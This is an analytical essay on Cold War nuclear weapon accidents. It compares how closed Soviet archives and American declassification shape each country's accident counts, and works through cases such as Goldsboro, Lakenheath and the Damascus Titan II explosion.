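# American and Soviet nuclear accident records and the effect of unequal access to archives

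## Why a count of accidents depends on who can see the records

During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union each built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons, and both had accidents with them. Bombers crashed, missiles exploded in their silos, and submarines sank with warheads on board. No known accident caused a nuclear explosion, but some scattered radioactive material and some left weapons on the sea floor.

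The public record of these accidents is much fuller for the United States than for the Soviet Union. The official American list, the Department of Defense's *Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving U.S. Nuclear Weapons 1950-1980*, has 32 entries, most of which give a date, an aircraft or missile, a place and the fate of the weapon. Neither the Soviet nor the Russian government has published a comprehensive equivalent. Pavel Podvig's *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025) relies mostly on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, because documentary evidence on Soviet accidents is "virtually nonexistent".

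Podvig could describe far fewer than 32 Soviet accidents. The Soviet armed forces may have handled their weapons more safely, but the difference could also come from closed archives, or from the fact that Soviet bombers did not fly with nuclear weapons on board. The totals alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

### Accidents and incidents

The figure of 32 rests on a definition. For the Department of Defense, a nuclear weapon accident (code name Broken Arrow) was an unexpected event involving nuclear weapons or their components that led to any of the following:

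- an accidental or unauthorized launch, firing or use of a nuclear-capable system by American or supported allied forces, of a kind that could create a risk of war;
- a nuclear detonation;
- a non-nuclear detonation, or the burning, of a weapon or a radioactive component;
- radioactive contamination;
- the seizure, theft or loss of a weapon or radioactive component, including dropping it from an aircraft in an emergency;
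- a public hazard, actual or implied.

An event can count as a nuclear accident even if nobody is hurt and the weapon could not have produced a nuclear explosion at the time. In November 1950, the crew of a B-50 bomber in difficulty dropped a bomb with no nuclear material inside it into the sea. Another accident was the disappearance over the Mediterranean in 1956 of a B-47 that carried two capsules of nuclear material but no bomb.

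An incident is a reported mishap less serious than those on this list. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Accident and Incident Public Affairs (PA) Guidance* (1993) defines a "significant incident", or Bent Spear, as an event that damages a weapon badly enough to need major rework or recertification, requires immediate action for safety or security, may provoke an adverse public reaction, or could lead to an accident. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Of Bent Spears and Broken Arrows* describes the best-known case, from 2007, when a B-52 flew across the United States with six nuclear-armed cruise missiles that crews had loaded by mistake. The Navy had a lower grade, Dull Sword, for anything less serious.

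The total depends on what officials count as an accident. In January 1966 a nuclear warhead separated from a Terrier missile at a naval station in Florida, fell about eight feet and was dented. The Defense Department included the event in a chronology of accident statements in 1968, but its researchers downgraded it to a significant incident in 1981. In ordinary usage, "accident" can cover much more than either category. *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Accidents* (1981), a commentary on the official list by the Center for Defense Information, a Washington research group run largely by retired officers, reports that the Air Force had disclosed 125 accidents at Titan missile sites in three states between 1975 and 1979, years for which the official list has no entries.

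The definition has also changed since then. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Accident Response Procedures (NARP)* (2013) counts as an accident any condition that damages the weapon and any event that makes an explosion or contamination more likely. The dented Terrier warhead seems to be an accident again under that wording, although the manual uses almost the same words under Bent Spear. It makes sense to use the 1981 wording throughout when comparing countries, since the count of 32 depends on it, but no Russian official has publicly sorted Soviet events by any such rule.

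### What sealed-pit weapons changed

The harm that an accident could do depended on how the bomb was built. With early American designs, crews kept the capsule of nuclear material separate from the bomb during most operations. Without the capsule, the bomb still contained a large quantity of high explosive and some natural uranium. In May 1957 a bomb of this type fell out of a B-36 on its approach to Kirtland Air Force Base in New Mexico. The explosive went off, destroyed the bomb and left a crater about 25 feet across and 12 feet deep. A nuclear explosion was impossible because the capsule was on the aircraft but not in the bomb. Surveyors found no radioactivity beyond the lip of the crater.

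In the late 1950s designers moved to sealed-pit weapons, in which the nuclear material sits permanently inside the weapon, surrounded by high explosive. Jason Weaver, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, explains in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that the change made weapons quicker to use and safer to handle, but meant that the core could no longer be removed as a precaution. Switches and sensors now had to keep electrical energy away from the detonators.

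This brought two dangers. The first was that a crash or fire could set off the high explosive and scatter plutonium. Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, warned in 1958 that plutonium might spread beyond the area of the blast and force an evacuation and a clean-up, according to documents in the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014). The second was that the switches would fail and the weapon would explode as designed. When a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in January 1961, the break-up started the fuzing sequence in both of its bombs. The accident damaged or activated three of the four safety mechanisms in one of them.

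Strauss's worry came true at Palomares, Spain, in 1966, when the high explosive in two bombs detonated on impact. American teams removed about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and vegetation. The worry came true again at Thule, Greenland, in 1968, when fire destroyed four bombs.

Contamination on that scale is also hard to keep secret. For diplomatic reasons, the Department of Defense withheld the location of every accident on foreign soil except these two, listing the others only under headings such as "Overseas Base". Sealed-pit weapons therefore made accidents worse and, at least when plutonium escaped abroad, more likely to become public.

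### From an event to a public record

An accident enters the historical record through official papers only if someone notices it and writes it down, an office keeps the paper, an agency releases it, and someone publishes it.

The two countries already differed in their opportunities for accidents. Until 1968, the United States kept some bombers in the air with nuclear weapons on board, a practice called airborne alert. The Soviet Union kept its bombers' weapons in storage. From 1958, a separate branch of the defence ministry, the 12th Main Directorate, had custody of these weapons and was responsible for handling them.

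People usually notice an accident without having to look for it, but not always. In 2008 a maintenance crew went to check a faulty sensor in a Minuteman III missile silo at F. E. Warren Air Force Base and found that there had been a fire five days earlier, which, Weaver recounts, nobody had known about. There is little reason to think that the two countries differed much in noticing large accidents, since any navy would notice the loss of a submarine.

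Record-keeping became routine in the United States only gradually. Carl Carlson, a physicist at Sandia, apparently drafted a study of weapon safety in 1959, and the National Security Archive describes him as collecting accident data from "recalcitrant" armed services. He recommended a channel for reporting every accident and incident to the Atomic Energy Commission. By the later 1960s officials were circulating compilations. One was the Defense Atomic Support Agency's *Accidents and Incidents Involving Nuclear Weapons*, a technical letter that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* put online in 2023. It combined reports from the armed services, contractors and civilian bodies, and the agency planned to add to it every quarter. The Defense Department also had a standing instruction on how to notify superiors of accidents and significant incidents. It is included in The Black Vault's *Broken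 Arrow Incidents*, a private online collection of released documents. The compilers of the official list still conceded that reporting rules had varied between the services in the early years, and thought it possible, though unlikely, that an early accident had gone unreported.

The Soviet armed forces did investigate serious events. After the false missile warning of September 1983, a high-level commission examined the cause and reported to the minister of defence. Podvig finds no systematic accounting of accidents with the weapons themselves, and he cannot tell how much internal analysis took place. A Soviet equivalent of the American technical letter may well exist, but it is also unclear whether Russian offices have kept such papers. By contrast, the American researchers who compiled the list of 32 in the winter of 1980–81 could use the files of the military services and the Department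 of Energy.

The two countries differ most plainly in how they release records. Under the US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone can request government records and sue if an agency refuses. Through a separate procedure, mandatory declassification review, a person can ask an agency to review a particular secret document and release what it can. The National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University, uses both procedures and sues when agencies refuse. It obtained Carlson's 1959 study through declassification review. Sandia's technical analysis of the Goldsboro bombs was released in response to a FOIA request. No comparable procedure has opened the Soviet files on weapon accidents.

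American releases can still be slow and partial. In The Black Vault's *Summaries of Nuclear Weapon and Material Accidents*, the site's founder describes requests that went from office to office for years before a set of accident summaries, one of them from 1968, arrived in September 2016. Many documents have passages blacked out, and one of the 32 entries on the official list, for an event in the Atlantic in the spring of 1968, reads only "Details remain classified." The normal policy at the time of an accident is to neither confirm nor deny that nuclear weapons were present, except to protect public safety or prevent public alarm.

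After a record is released, someone still has to publish it, and the whole process can take decades. In 1969, Parker Jones, an engineer at Sandia, wrote a secret memorandum about the Goldsboro crash. The journalist Eric Schlosser obtained it through FOIA, and *The Guardian* published it in 2013. Even accidents that have been made public may be missing from the official count. Four launches of Thor missiles failed at Johnston Island in the Pacific in 1962. According to Maggelet and Oskins (2014), in *How Many Broken Arrows?*, the Defense Department told the press about at least two of them at the time, yet all four are missing from the list of 32, and the two researchers do not know why.

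Published accounts of Soviet accidents mostly come from people who were present, often speaking or writing decades later, and no released file exists to check them against. For example, a fire and explosion during the loading of a missile onto a submarine at Vilyuchinsk, in Kamchatka, threw a nuclear warhead into the bay. Podvig's 2025 paper, which cites a 2008 article, dates the accident to September 1977, but his website, the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, dates it to September 1976.

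In the same post, from February 2026, he mentions two further accidents that he knows only by word of mouth. In one, a torpedo or cruise missile launched itself while sailors were loading it onto a ship of the Northern Fleet, and came down on the far side of the bay. In the other, apparently in the 1990s, a missile caught fire while hanging from a crane. He left both out of his paper because he could find no documented account of either. If the stories are accurate, any count based on documents will miss these two accidents, even though people saw them happen.

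### Exposure, accident rate and recording probability

Three quantities together determine how many accidents the public can count:

recorded accidents = exposure × accident rate × recording probability

Exposure is the number of occasions on which an accident could happen, such as flights with weapons on board, loadings or submarine patrols. The accident rate is the number of accidents per unit of exposure, so multiplying the two gives the number of accidents that occurred. The recording probability is the chance that an accident appears in records the public can read.

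Suppose, with numbers invented for the purpose, that two states each have 40 accidents. State A's accidents reach the public record with probability 0.8 and State B's with probability 0.2. The public counts 32 accidents for A and 8 for B, and A looks four times as dangerous although the two are identical. (The 32 matches the official American total only for convenience, and the 8 is not an estimate of anything Soviet.)

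The recording probability is the product of the chances of getting through each step after the accident, so one obstructed step can greatly reduce it. If an accident has a 95 percent chance of passing each of the five steps from noticing to publication, its overall chance is 0.95 to the fifth power, or about 0.77. If the chance of release falls to 25 percent and the other four steps stay the same, the overall chance is about 0.20. State B could be as scrupulous as State A about noticing accidents, writing reports and keeping them, and still appear to have had about a quarter as many accidents. Witnesses who speak without documents reduce this effect, because they can make accidents known even when the files are closed.

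The same counts of 32 and 8 can arise with no difference in recording. Every number in the table is invented, and an "operation" is any occasion on which a weapon could have an accident.

| Case | Operations | Accident rate | True accidents | Recording probability | Recorded accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 4,000 | 1 in 100 | 40 | 0.8 | 32 |
| State B, records differ | 4,000 | 1 in 100 | 40 | 0.2 | 8 |
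| State B, exposure differs | 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 10 | 0.8 | 8 |
| State B, safety differs | 4,000 | 1 in 400 | 10 | 0.8 | 8 |
| State B, all three differ | 1,000 | 1 in 50 | 20 | 0.4 | 8 |

In the last row, State B is twice as likely as State A to have an accident each time it handles a weapon. Its public record still shows only a quarter as many accidents, because it handles weapons less often and discloses a smaller share of its accidents. Each public total gives only the product of the accident rate per handling, the number of handlings and the share of accidents disclosed, so learning anything about safety requires outside information on the last two.

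The relation gives only average results, and with numbers this small, chance alone could turn an expected 8 into 5 or 11 in a real case. It also uses a single recording probability for every accident, although a sunken submarine is far more likely to become known than a dropped warhead.

### Three explanations to test

Three factors could explain the difference between the American and Soviet records. Soviet accidents may have happened and stayed hidden. The Soviet armed forces may also have exposed their weapons to fewer situations in which an accident could occur. Finally, one side may have had fewer accidents for the same exposure because of better design, training or procedure.

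Podvig puts most weight on exposure, and regards the absence of armed bomber patrols as the most important influence on the number and seriousness of Soviet accidents. He is also fairly confident that the most serious accidents are known, but this claim rests on the same sparse sources whose completeness is in doubt. It is more persuasive for disasters with many witnesses than for the kind of loading accident he had to leave out, and he acknowledges that some incidents may have gone unreported.

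Exposure and safety are also hard to separate. Soviet crews installed warheads on silo-based missiles only after the missile was in its silo and fully fuelled. This looks like a lower accident rate if accidents are counted per missile deployed, but if they are counted per fuelling with a warhead attached, exposure is zero because no such fuellings took place. The unit therefore determines whether a cautious practice counts as greater care or as fewer chances for an accident. Exposure also depends on choices, such as the decision to fly bombers with live weapons on board.

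If unequal access to records is the main cause of the gap between the American and Soviet counts, the gap should narrow for accidents that foreigners could detect without Soviet help, and for any class of accident on which Moscow later opened its files. If exposure is the main cause, the gap should narrow when one divides accidents by the number of flights, loadings or patrols. A gap that remained after both adjustments would be evidence that whichever country then had the lower accident rate was actually safer.

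## The American record: official lists and documents released on request

The official American total rose from at least 14 accidents in 1968 to 32 in 1981. Only one of the accidents added in those years was new. The others had happened up to three decades earlier. Documents that researchers later obtained under FOIA raised the number of known mishaps, large and small, to about 1,000. They also showed that some of the 32 accidents had been more dangerous than the official summaries suggested.

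### The official lists, 1968 to 1981

In 1968, the year of the Thule crash, the Defense Department released a "Chronology of Nuclear Accident Statements". When the department compiled its list of 32, it marked the 12 events that had already appeared in this chronology. The chronology also included two events that the later researchers rejected: the dented Terrier warhead and a Titan I missile that had supposedly burned in its silo near Moses Lake, Washington, in March 1963. The researchers found that only a small retrorocket had fired in the Titan incident, without damaging the missile or the warhead, so accidents could also be exaggerated in early disclosures.

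Ten of the 12 accidents happened in the United States or just off its coast, and the other two were at Palomares and Thule. None happened before February 1958, although the list of 32 includes 11 earlier accidents. The reason may be that the chronology, judging by its title, covered events on which officials had already made a statement. They had little choice about making one when a bomber crashed in Kentucky or a bomb exploded near houses in South Carolina.

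The Air Force released 26 summaries in 1977. They covered the 12 accidents in the chronology and 14 others, including three at overseas bases and ten from before February 1958. In September 1980 a repairman working in a Titan II silo at Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a heavy socket, which punctured a fuel tank. About eight and a half hours later the fuel vapour exploded, killing one man and injuring 21 others. Officials wrote a 27th summary after this accident.

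The researchers who compiled the list of 32 that winter added five more:

- a B-50 crew's emergency release of a bomb over water in November 1950;
- the crash of a Navy P-5M patrol aircraft in the Pacific in 1959;
- an explosion at an Atomic Energy Commission storage building in Texas in 1963;
- the loss of a Navy A-4 attack aircraft and its bomb from a carrier in 1965;
- the still classified event in the Atlantic in the spring of 1968, probably the sinking of the submarine USS *Scorpion*.

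Only the B-50 belonged to the Air Force. The 1977 release was therefore nearly complete for the Air Force, and the total grew in 1981 mainly because someone also asked the Navy and the nuclear agencies.

| Year of release | Document | Accidents covered | Of these, on the list of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | Defense Department chronology | at least 14 | 12 |
| 1977 | Air Force summaries | 26 | 26 |
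| 1980 | The same, with the Titan II explosion | 27 | 27 |
| 1981 | Defense Department list | 32 | 32 |

The figures show roughly how the recording probability changed. By the spring of 1968, 31 of the 32 accidents had happened. Someone who relied on the chronology that year would have known of 12 of those 31, or 39 percent, and the Air Force release raised the share to 84 percent. Both percentages are too high if the list of 32 is incomplete. If the department had published nothing after 1968, its official total would still be 14, and the contrast with the Soviet Union would look much smaller, even though the same American accidents would have happened.

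The 1981 list describes itself as complete, "to the best of our knowledge", apart from a reservation about uneven reporting in the early years. Its entry on the P-5M had to be reissued as a "corrected copy" in January 1982. The list's introduction says that nuclear weapons "are never carried on training flights", which may have been true in 1981, but its entry for July 1950 records that a B-50 on a training mission flew into the ground at Lebanon, Ohio, and the high explosive in its bomb detonated.

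### The 1967 compilation and the Sandia total

Officials wrote a much longer account for their own commanders than the public summaries of 1968 to 1981. The Defense Atomic Support Agency issued it as a 225-page technical letter in October 1967, and its main appendix nominally covers July 1957 to March 1967. Schlosser obtained the letter under FOIA while researching *Command and Control* (2013), his history of American nuclear accidents. He told Drollette (2023), in *Interview with Eric Schlosser* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*), that it lists about 1,000 accidents and incidents. The official list has 21 accidents for the same period.

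Much of the difference comes from a looser use of the word "accident". The letter's opening entry concerns a training bomb that contained no explosive. Ground crew lowered it from a bomber with its arming plugs in place and its arming wires still attached to the aircraft. The wires pulled out, the normal firing sequence began, and current fired the thin bridge wires in the detonators. The compilers had reports of three very similar mishaps, and evidently thought them worth circulating because the same mistake with a live bomb would have fired real detonators.

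Schlosser describes some of the 1,000 events as "very, very mundane and trivial" and others as really serious, but he does not give a number for either. The first 43 accident entries give some idea of the mixture:

- Ten concern only inert or training weapons. One of these fell on a tennis court when its parachute failed during a test.
- Eleven seem to match accidents on the official list. Since one entry combines three crashes, they cover 13 of the 32.
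- The other 22 are mostly damage to real weapons or their parts. Crews crushed detonators with the wrong bolt or fitting, hoists broke, and bombs fell off trailers. At the end of a 22-hour mission, a tired crewman reached for the lever that opened the bomb doors and dropped the bomb instead.

These proportions may not hold for the whole document, because the compilers listed the less serious "incidents" separately. In one incident, a truck hit a parked bomb carrier at night but did not damage the bomb. In another, sailors were moving a bomb between two ships in rough seas when the line went slack. The bomb came off its hook and floated until they recovered it with about a pint of water inside.

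The early entries have no dates and hardly any place names, so matching them to the official list takes some guesswork. The three combined crashes seem to be those of April, July and August 1950, well before the period the appendix is supposed to cover. Another entry describes a hydrogen bomb that was dropped accidentally and whose primary, or first stage, exploded on impact. This could be another account of the 1957 accident near Kirtland or an event missing from the official list.

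One entry is harder to reconcile with the official list. A faulty heater started a fire in a storage building and ignited 762-millimetre rocket motors. The heat burned the explosives in a T-4 atomic demolition munition, a nuclear charge that troops would place on the ground by hand. The T-4 was a "war reserve" weapon, meaning one from the stockpile. Under the 1981 definition, the burning of a nuclear weapon is an accident even if the weapon is unassembled, yet the list of 32 includes no such fire. Its compilers also wrote that the Army had never had an event serious enough to include, and that the Marine Corps had had no accidents at all. The entry does not identify the owner, but demolition charges and rockets of that size were equipment for ground forces. Either the compilers missed the fire or they applied their definition less strictly than they wrote it.

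The other large total comes from Schlosser's *Command and Control*. According to the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes*, he learned through FOIA of at least 700 "significant" accidents and incidents involving 1,250 weapons between 1950 and 1968. The same finding, attributed to a Sandia study, also circulates as "at least 1,200 weapons" up to March 1968. The two versions are compatible because 700 is the number of events, while 1,200 and 1,250 are numbers of weapons. One event can involve several weapons. A B-58 that skidded off an icy taxiway in Indiana and caught fire in December 1964 was carrying five. The Sandia total averages a little under two weapons per event.

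Sandia counted fewer events over 18 years than the technical letter did over ten, probably because Sandia included only "significant" ones. If the Sandia researchers drew on the same reports, at most 700 of the roughly 1,000 events in the letter met their standard. At least 300 fell short, and probably more, since some of the 700 happened before July 1957. This is only a rough lower limit on the number of minor events. It assumes that the two groups saw the same material, which is uncertain, because two of Sandia's leading safety engineers had never seen the letter until Schlosser showed it to them.

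These totals are therefore poor substitutes for the 32. Comparing 1,000 American events with a few Soviet disasters means comparing incidents as minor as a dented casing in one country with the worst accidents in the other. The letter is still useful because it shows how many small mishaps an armed force can have for each accident it later acknowledges, in this case around 50.

### Goldsboro and its switches

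The crash at Goldsboro in January 1961 was always public knowledge. It appeared in the 1968 chronology and in each later list, but the public did not learn for decades how close one of the bombs had come to exploding.

The Department of Defense's 1981 summary describes the accident in one short paragraph. The right wing of a B-52 on airborne alert failed, and two weapons separated from the aircraft as it broke up. One came down by parachute with little damage. The other fell free and broke apart. Five of the eight crew members survived. Workers dug down 50 feet in waterlogged farmland but did not recover a part of one weapon that contained uranium, and the Air Force bought the right to control digging there. The summary ends with an assurance that the area has no detectable radiation and no hazard. It does not mention arming, fuzing or switches.

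Parker Jones's secret 1969 memorandum focused on the safety of the Mark 39 bomb. According to Connecticut Public's *Document Sheds New Light On The Time The U.S. Almost Nuked Itself* (2013), Jones supervised Sandia's nuclear weapons safety department. In the Los Angeles Times's summary of his reasoning, one of the bomb's four safety mechanisms was no help once the bomb was in the air, and the break-up of the aircraft defeated two others. That left what Jones called one "simple, dynamo-technology, low-voltage switch". Had it shorted, he wrote, the result could have been "bad news — in spades". A B-52 that broke up in flight was likely to release its bombs in a nearly normal way, and he judged the Mark 39's safety inadequate for airborne alert.

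Jones reviewed the accident eight years later. In an analysis completed in February 1961, two Sandia engineers had explained what happened to each bomb. Their analysis became public in 2014, when the National Security Archive posted a censored version.

Both bombs were set to "safe", but the aircraft's break-up started their fuzing as the crew would have done on purpose. In the bomb that landed intact, which the engineers called Weapon 1, the break-up pulled out the safing pins that kept the generator from supplying electrical power. The crew would normally have extracted these pins by pulling cords called lanyards. After the pins came out, the parachute opened and the bomb continued through its arming steps. It did not explode because the arm/safe switch, controlled from a unit called the T-249, was still at "safe".

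Weapon 2 fell without a working parachute, so its timer never started the high-voltage battery, and it was not close to exploding. But the engineers who examined its switch were surprised to find that the impact had turned the indicator drum from "safe" to "armed". The impact had also wrecked the electrical contacts the bomb needed to explode. A crash could therefore move the type of switch that had kept Weapon 1 from exploding.

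This detail does not appear in the 1981 summary, and press accounts of the Jones memorandum concentrated on Weapon 1. It weakens the reassuring conclusion that the last barrier worked exactly as its designers intended. That barrier, a switch, did work in Weapon 1, but the Archive also noted that the same kind of switch had failed in other incidents. The Sandia engineers were worried enough about the lanyards to ask for them to be removed quickly from every bomb of this family on airborne alert. General Thomas Power, who commanded the bomber force, had complained about the lanyards in February 1959, almost two years before the crash.

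The Energy Department released a fuller version of the analysis in 2021 to Government Attic, a website that publishes documents obtained under FOIA. The National Security Archive (2022) reposted it with a second, previously unreleased Sandia report on the crash. The fuller version has charts comparing the normal arming sequence with what each bomb did, and it confirms that Weapon 1 went through the normal sequence apart from the switch. Each bomb had a yield of about 4 megatons.

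Some specialists thought the publicity was overdone. The arms control analyst Michael Krepon wrote in September 2013 that there was "nothing new" in the press coverage, in a post now included in Arms Control Wonk's *Broken arrows and near misses*. He was right that people in the field already knew of the accident. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, had said within a few years that only "the failure of two wires to cross" had prevented a nuclear explosion. But the public evidence on Weapon 2, which matters most for judging how far luck was involved, improved after Krepon wrote.

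Goldsboro counted as one accident in 1968 and 1981, and it still does today. Fifty years of disclosure changed the public's idea of how serious the accident had been, but not the American total. The same happened on a smaller scale with a Minuteman missile in South Dakota. In December 1964 a retrorocket fired while two airmen were repairing the silo's security system, and the warhead fell about 75 feet to the floor. According to the official summary, all the safety devices operated properly. In a January 1965 report, also released in 2021, Sandia staff thought that the technicians recovering the warhead could have caused a serious mishap if they had not isolated it from static and other electricity.

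Without such reports, outsiders would have had only the assurances officials gave one another at the time. In August 1958, less than two and a half years before the Goldsboro crash, a briefing officer told President Eisenhower that the probability of an accidental nuclear explosion of a sealed-pit weapon with proper controls "approaches zero".

### Errors and omissions in the list of 32

In January 1961, an American F-100D fighter stood on alert at Lakenheath, an air base in eastern England. When the pilot started the engine, the fuel tanks under the wings dropped off by mistake and ruptured on the runway. The fuel caught fire around a Mark 28 hydrogen bomb mounted on the aircraft, and firefighters put out the flames before the bomb's high explosive could detonate. The accident is not on the list of 32. Schlosser, who found it in a document released under FOIA, told Drollette that the American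 and British governments had both denied it.

The definition of an accident does not explain why the Lakenheath accident is missing from the Department of Defense's list. In January 1959, an F-100 at a base in the Pacific had nearly the same accident. The pilot pressed the starter button during a practice alert, the external tanks fell off, and the fuel burned for about seven minutes with a nuclear weapon on the wing. The Department listed this accident even though the capsule of nuclear material was nowhere near the aircraft. The bomb at Lakenheath was fully assembled, so that accident should be on the list too.

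Schlosser explains the omission by saying that accidents overseas are "easier to sweep under the rug". This is plausible but cannot be the whole explanation, because the list includes three accidents at unnamed foreign bases. The compilers may never have found the report, or they may have left the accident out because of the earlier denials. The omission affects more than the total, because the weapon involved was a Mark 28. In the mid-1970s, according to the National Security Archive, Sandia's experts named the Mark 28, by then called the B28, as one of four weapons that needed urgent attention because they might explode in an accident.

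The entry for 5 December 1965 gives the wrong distance from land. It describes an A-4 with a nuclear weapon rolling off the elevator of an unnamed aircraft carrier in the Pacific and sinking with its pilot, "more than 500 miles from land". In May 1989 two researchers, William Arkin of the Institute for Policy Studies and Joshua Handler of Greenpeace, identified the ship as USS *Ticonderoga*. The Los Angeles Times' *H-Bomb Lost at Sea in '65 Off Okinawa, U.S. Admits* reported their findings from the ship's logs. The carrier was sailing from duty off Vietnam to Yokosuka, Japan, and the aircraft sank in water 16,200 feet deep. Okinawa lay about 200 miles to the west, and the closest island was only 70 miles away.

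The distance of 500 miles was correct if measured from mainland China. Arkin accused the Navy of deliberately misleading the public, and a spokesman declined to discuss the charge. The Navy had a motive, since Japanese policy barred ships carrying nuclear weapons from the country's ports, and the news caused an outcry in Japan. Whatever the intention, anyone who trusted the official summary had a wrong idea of the accident for eight years.

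Arkin and Handler read the Navy's deck logs at the National Archives, which held them as ordinary ships' records, so they needed neither a leak nor a lawsuit. It is easier to show that an official statement is false when other offices keep and release their own, slightly different records of the same day.

The official list and the technical letter of 1967 also differ in smaller ways. In October 1959 a B-52 and a tanker aircraft collided over Kentucky. According to the official summary, searchers recovered the bomber's two weapons "intact", although one had partly burned. The Defense Atomic Support Agency wrote that neither bomb had burned but both had suffered extreme internal damage.

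The letter also gives a fuller account of what seems to be the January 1958 runway fire at an "Overseas Base". According to the official summary, there was some contamination near the wreck, a fire truck and one fireman's clothing needed washing, and the runway was clean once crews had removed the asphalt. According to the letter, the capsule of nuclear material apparently melted into the heavily contaminated slag of the aircraft, and bomb disposal staff carried radioactive particles on their shoes into their car and back to their home base. The agency considered these men's exposure well below the health limits of the time, so the letter is more candid than the summary but does not describe much greater harm.

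The list also includes events that are irrelevant to the danger of an accidental nuclear explosion because they could not have caused one. Schlosser counts 16 of them among the 32 entries, and the entries support his count. In 13 of the 16, the bomb had no live nuclear capsule inserted or no nuclear material at all. The other three are the B-47 that vanished with two capsules but no bomb, the explosion in Texas among parts from dismantled weapons, and a fire in Ohio aboard a cargo aircraft carrying only components. Twelve of the 16 happened before April 1958, when most American bombs still had removable capsules.

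Some events that came closer to that danger are not on the list. One of Schlosser's documents describes a rocket-propelled version of the Mark 7 bomb that a crew unloaded from a Navy aircraft in the spring of 1960. The weapon was fully armed, and its X-unit, which stores the charge for the detonators, was charged. The official definition did not rank events by danger, and this one falls outside most of its categories because nothing burned, leaked or went missing. The compilers did publish that definition, and most of their entries fit it, so Schlosser goes too far in calling the figure of 32 "completely arbitrary". But the Lakenheath fire shows that they did not apply the definition to every event, and the T-4 fire suggests the same.

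### What is still secret or has become secret again

The United States has also become less open at times. The best example among the accident papers is a history by William Stevens, who worked in nuclear weapons safety for about three decades. He wrote *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (2001) to describe "in an unclassified manner" how the laboratory had made its choices about safety, security and control. Sandia distributed the history at a higher classification than he had intended. Stevens wrote a shorter version to get around the problem, but the Energy Department classified it as secret.

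The National Security Archive requested the history in March 2014 and posted a censored copy in November 2022. Much of the section on the Goldsboro crash is missing. The department had already released the far more detailed Sandia reports on the same crash, and the Archive doubts that the deleted passages are sensitive. Different reviewers had apparently reached different decisions about the same accident. The technical letter of 1967 also still has deletions, for which the censors cited the Atomic Energy Act. Most of the visible gaps in its early pages hide the type of weapon or details of the weapon's internal damage.

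The act also keeps the locations of many overseas accidents secret. It created a category called "formerly restricted data", which covers the military use of nuclear weapons and is still classified despite its name. According to the National Security Archive's *New History of Nuclear Weapons Control (and Lack Thereof)* (2013), the rules prevent officials from naming most countries where the United States kept nuclear weapons. They also blocked the release of the site of a 1958 accident. Yet State Department papers in the National Archives describe a bomber that burned with a nuclear weapon on board at Sidi Slimane, Morocco, at the end of January 1958. The date and circumstances match those of the fire at the "Overseas Base".

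Some records were opened and then closed again. The Kyl-Lott Amendment required the Energy Department to search files already public in the National Archives for nuclear information that officials had released by mistake. The National Security Archive (2023) found documents that had been withheld for about 20 years as a result. Two of them concerned American negotiations with Japan over the return of Okinawa and did not mention nuclear weapons. Defense Department reviewers also blacked out information that other agencies had published years before. Requests for declassification faced a 12-year backlog.

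Reader Supported News' *State Department Erases 15 Pages of Nuclear History* reports that a volume of official diplomatic documents reappeared in January 2025 without 15 pages on Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise that some historians think Soviet leaders feared was cover for an attack. A brief note marks the gap but gives no reason for it. The pages are about a war scare, not a weapon accident, but their removal shows that published documents can later become unavailable. In 2025 the Energy Department, which oversees Sandia, gave the National Security Archive three business days to clarify a FOIA request, according to the Archive's *2026 postings and publications* (2026).

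New material on accidents still comes out, though slowly. In June 2025 the National Security Archive published *The United States and Greenland, Part I* (2025), a collection of declassified papers on the decisions behind secret American deployments in Greenland. Its October companion, *The United States and Greenland* (2025), covers the Thule crash and the political crisis it caused in Denmark, whose government had a policy against nuclear weapons. The Archive's 2026 listing, up to 18 November, includes no new documents on a weapon accident.

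Researchers can often tell what is missing from the American record. Stevens lists more than 200 reports by Sandia and others at the back of his history. Many are still classified, but anyone can request them by title.

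## Accidents made public by insiders, journalists and campaigners

Even open official files have gaps. Some mistakes with nuclear weapons never led to a report, and many reports leave out who gave an order, who objected and what the crew feared at the time. Witnesses have filled some of these gaps in both countries. Few were whistleblowers in the strict sense of people who expose a danger in their own organisation without its permission. Most had retired before they spoke, and some had official permission to speak. They ran less risk than whistleblowers, but often described events from decades earlier.

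### The explosion at Damascus

The Titan II explosion of September 1980 was public from the start. Television crews were already near the gate when the missile blew up at about three in the morning. The Defense Department's summary, which *The Broken Arrow Project* reproduces, ends with the assurance that the Air Force recovered the warhead intact and that there was no contamination. The summary includes very little about the eight and a half hours between the dropped socket and the explosion.

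Much of what the public knows about those hours comes from the men on the site, who appear in PBS Wisconsin's *Command and Control, Full Film* (2017), a documentary based on Schlosser's book. Dave Powell, who dropped the socket, was 21. He says his team had been on duty for about eleven and a half hours before they could enter the silo. A recent change to the checklist required a torque wrench, but Powell had left it in the truck, so he used a ratchet, as he had for three years. The socket fell off the ratchet. When fuel began spraying out of the missile, he radioed only that he could see a milky white cloud, because he did not want to alarm the missile commander. Holder, one of the launch crew in the control centre, says at least half an hour passed before they learned about the hole in the missile.

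The Strategic Air Command, which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles, then directed the response from its headquarters in Nebraska. Moser, the local wing commander, had been in his job for three months. He recalls that General Lloyd Leavitt, who made the main decisions, had no missile experience that he knew of, and that nobody on alert knew anything about the warhead. The launch crew had left the control centre on orders, so nobody was inside to open the doors and the next team had to break in with a crowbar. A vapour meter went to the top of its scale. Ben Scallorn, a colonel and Titan II expert advising from Louisiana, says he knew it was wrong when Leavitt told the men to press on.

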